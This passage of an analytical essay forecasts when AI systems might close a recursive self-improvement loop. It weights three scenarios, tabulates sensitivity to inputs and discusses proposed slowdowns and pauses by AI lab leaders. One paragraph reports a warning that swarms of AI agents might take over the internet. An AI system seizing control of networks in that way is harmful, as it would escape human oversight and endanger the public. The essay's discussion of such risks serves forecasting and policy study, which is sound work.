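In the first scenario, Clark and Todd are roughly right. Research judgement catches up within a few model generations, and companies let AI systems make the last technical decisions. This scenario gets a weight of 30% because it is a serious possibility, but forecasts from people close to the industry are not settled.

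In the second scenario, AI does nearly all the engineering, but people keep choosing directions and judging results for a long time. Limits on money and chip supply slow the growth of computing power in the early 2030s. A steady 3% chance a year is a crude assumption, because in this scenario the chance would probably start lower and rise later.

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways the third scenario could happen without a ban. Self-improvement could stall because developers can't produce good enough feedback fast enough, or because the resources needed to sustain it grow explosively. Factories and other physical work would also slow self-improvement. If progress stalls, a forecaster has little to use except the base rate.

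To get the forecast, multiply each scenario's probability by its weight and add the results:

- For 2041: 0.30 × 99.5% + 0.45 × 37% + 0.25 × 4% = 47%.
- For 2076: 0.30 × 100% + 0.45 × 78% + 0.25 × 12% = 68%.

### Deliberate slowdown

Chalmers listed a deliberate decision as one of the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion. In 2026, people who run AI companies began to ask for a milder version. Semafor reported that Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026).

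On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an immediate slowdown, warning that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Critics said the proposal would also protect Anthropic's market position.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's plan, which has several levels. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses would be the easiest to agree on. It would be harder for the United States and its adversaries to agree to test models before release, and harder still to set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Competition, profit, President Trump's opposition and the difficulty of getting China to cooperate all stand in the way. Of the proposed measures, only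 the speed limit would directly affect the forecast.

Most public forecasts about regulation don't cover limits on using AI to build better AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. But a company that can't release a model can still use it to build the next one, and may have more chips free to do so. The 50% estimate should therefore have little effect on a forecast of AI self-improvement.

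A lasting worldwide stop would need the main chip-owning countries to agree, inspect each other and keep this up for decades. Such a stop accounts for perhaps 10 of the third scenario's 25 points. A temporary pause or a speed limit seems more likely. If all work towards a closed loop stopped tomorrow for ten years and then resumed as before, the forecast for 2041 would drop from 47% to 32%, but the forecast for 2076 only from 68% to 64%. A permanent speed limit that halved the annual chance in every scenario would lower the 2041 forecast less than the pause, to 37%, but the 2076 forecast more, to 55%.

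### Which inputs matter at each date

Changing one input at a time shows where better evidence would help most.

| Change | 2041 | 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 68% |
| Move 20 points of weight from slow progress to "soon" | 60% | 73% |
| Move 20 points from "soon" to slow progress | 35% | 64% |
| Move 20 points from slow progress to "stalls or stopped" | 41% | 55% |
| Slow progress: 1% a year instead of 3% | 37% | 51% |
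| "Soon": 15% a year instead of 30% | 45% | 68% |
| Base rate: first-year chance of 1/100 instead of 1/300 | 48% | 71% |

For 2041, the most important input is the probability that the self-improvement loop closes soon. Research on current systems can help estimate it, for example by repeating the same tests of open-ended research ability on each new model. Whether "soon" means two years or six hardly affects the forecast, although this is one of the most debated questions.

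The 2076 forecast depends much more than the 2041 forecast does on whether progress can stall permanently and, if progress is slow, how likely success is each year. There is far less evidence on either question. Experiments on today's models can't show whether success will require a method nobody has invented, or whether a treaty would last forty years. A month spent studying the latest models should therefore make a forecaster noticeably more confident about 2041 but hardly more confident about 2076.

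### If nothing has happened by 2030

In this mix, the event has a 28% chance of happening by the end of 2030. If four years pass without it, the forecaster removes that 28% and rescales the remaining probability to total 100%. The forecast for 2041 then falls 20 points, to (47.3 − 28.2)/(100 − 28.2), or 27%, and the forecast for 2076 falls 12 points, to 56%.

The weights also change, because four years without a closed loop would have had a 24% chance under "soon", 89% under slow progress and 99% under "stalls or stopped". The weight on "soon" drops from 30% to 10%, while slow progress rises to about 56% and "stalls or stopped" to 34%.

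Clark would draw a much stronger conclusion, and sooner. Clark writes that if the loop hasn't closed by the end of 2028, that will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in current methods. But Clark gives this outcome a 40% chance, so it wouldn't be very surprising. Suppose current methods had an 80% chance of being good enough and, if they were, a 75% chance of closing the loop by then, which gives Clark's 60%. If the loop then didn't close, the chance that the methods are deficient would rise from 20% to 50%, which is a large increase but far from proof.

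The reason for a failure matters too. If AI systems could do the work but companies kept people involved for safety, the technical case would be as strong as before, and the forecast would depend on how long companies kept that policy. Slow progress would become more likely if time horizons had reached a year but AI still chose poor research problems, and a stall would become more likely if models had stopped improving altogether.

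Evidence can also raise the forecast before the event happens. Suppose an AI system trained a small general-purpose model from start to finish next month, and that this was nine times as likely in the "soon" scenario as in the stalled one, and five times as likely in the slow scenario as in the stalled one. Multiplying the scenarios' weights by 9, 5 and 1 and rescaling gives 52% for soon, 43% for slow and 5% for stalled. The forecasts would rise to about 68% for 2041 and 86% for 2076.

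A forecaster should choose such tests in advance but not rely on only one. Todd wrote that a time horizon of about six hours at 80% reliability for Mythos Preview would be a sign of acceleration. METR's estimate in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the test came out negative. In November METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled. The earlier result may have been negative because METR's tasks were too easy to measure the model well, or because the acceleration was clearer in later models.

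### A firmer probability than date

In this mix, the probability of a closed loop passes 25% in 2030, 50% in 2044 and 75% only around 2103, so the date is almost unknown. Yet the probability for 2076 stays between 51% and 73% under every change in the table. Moving 20 points of weight from "soon" to slow progress delays the median date from 2044 to 2056 but lowers the probability for 2076 by only 4 points.

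The date of arrival depends on everything that could speed it up or delay it, but the probability of arrival by 2076 depends only on what could delay it past that year. If one path closes the self-improvement loop in 2029 and another in 2060, a forecaster can predict arrival by 2076 without knowing which path the world is on. The expert panel's answers show the same pattern. The median expert is 80% confident of arrival before 2100, although the middle half of the conditional forecast runs from 2039 to 2065.

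The fifty-year probability depends on the weight given to a permanent stall or stop. If that weight is badly wrong, the probability will be wrong too, and nobody will be able to check it for a long time.

### Signs of false confidence

The easiest flaw to spot in a forecast is a single year with no range. The medians of the panel's experts and superforecasters are three years apart, but the experts' own quartiles are 26 years apart, so the difference between the groups means very little. A missing condition is harder to spot. For example, "AGI by 2050" leaves out that the survey's 2050 estimate assumed AGI would arrive this century.

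Agreement among forecasters can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Clark, Todd and Cotra all rely heavily on measurements from METR and Anthropic, so an error in those measurements would affect all three forecasts. Interviewees in Field et al. said that their colleagues tended to think as they did, and that believers in rapid progress often leave universities for the leading companies. Ten forecasts from one company may therefore amount to only two or three independent opinions.

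Precise output from a model is another warning sign. The 47% above depends on weights that a reasonable person could change by 20 points, so its second digit is meaningless. A range for 2076 that is no wider than the range for 2041 is also grounds for suspicion.

Finally, it helps to check what would have changed the forecaster's mind, and whether the target has moved since. One of Field and colleagues' participants named a 40-hour time horizon as a milestone one could "put on a calendar". Models have now reached roughly that level on METR's new tasks, but people still direct AI research, so the milestone was weaker evidence than it might have seemed. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had done so. OpenAI had chosen the date and the definition itself, and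 it also judged the result.
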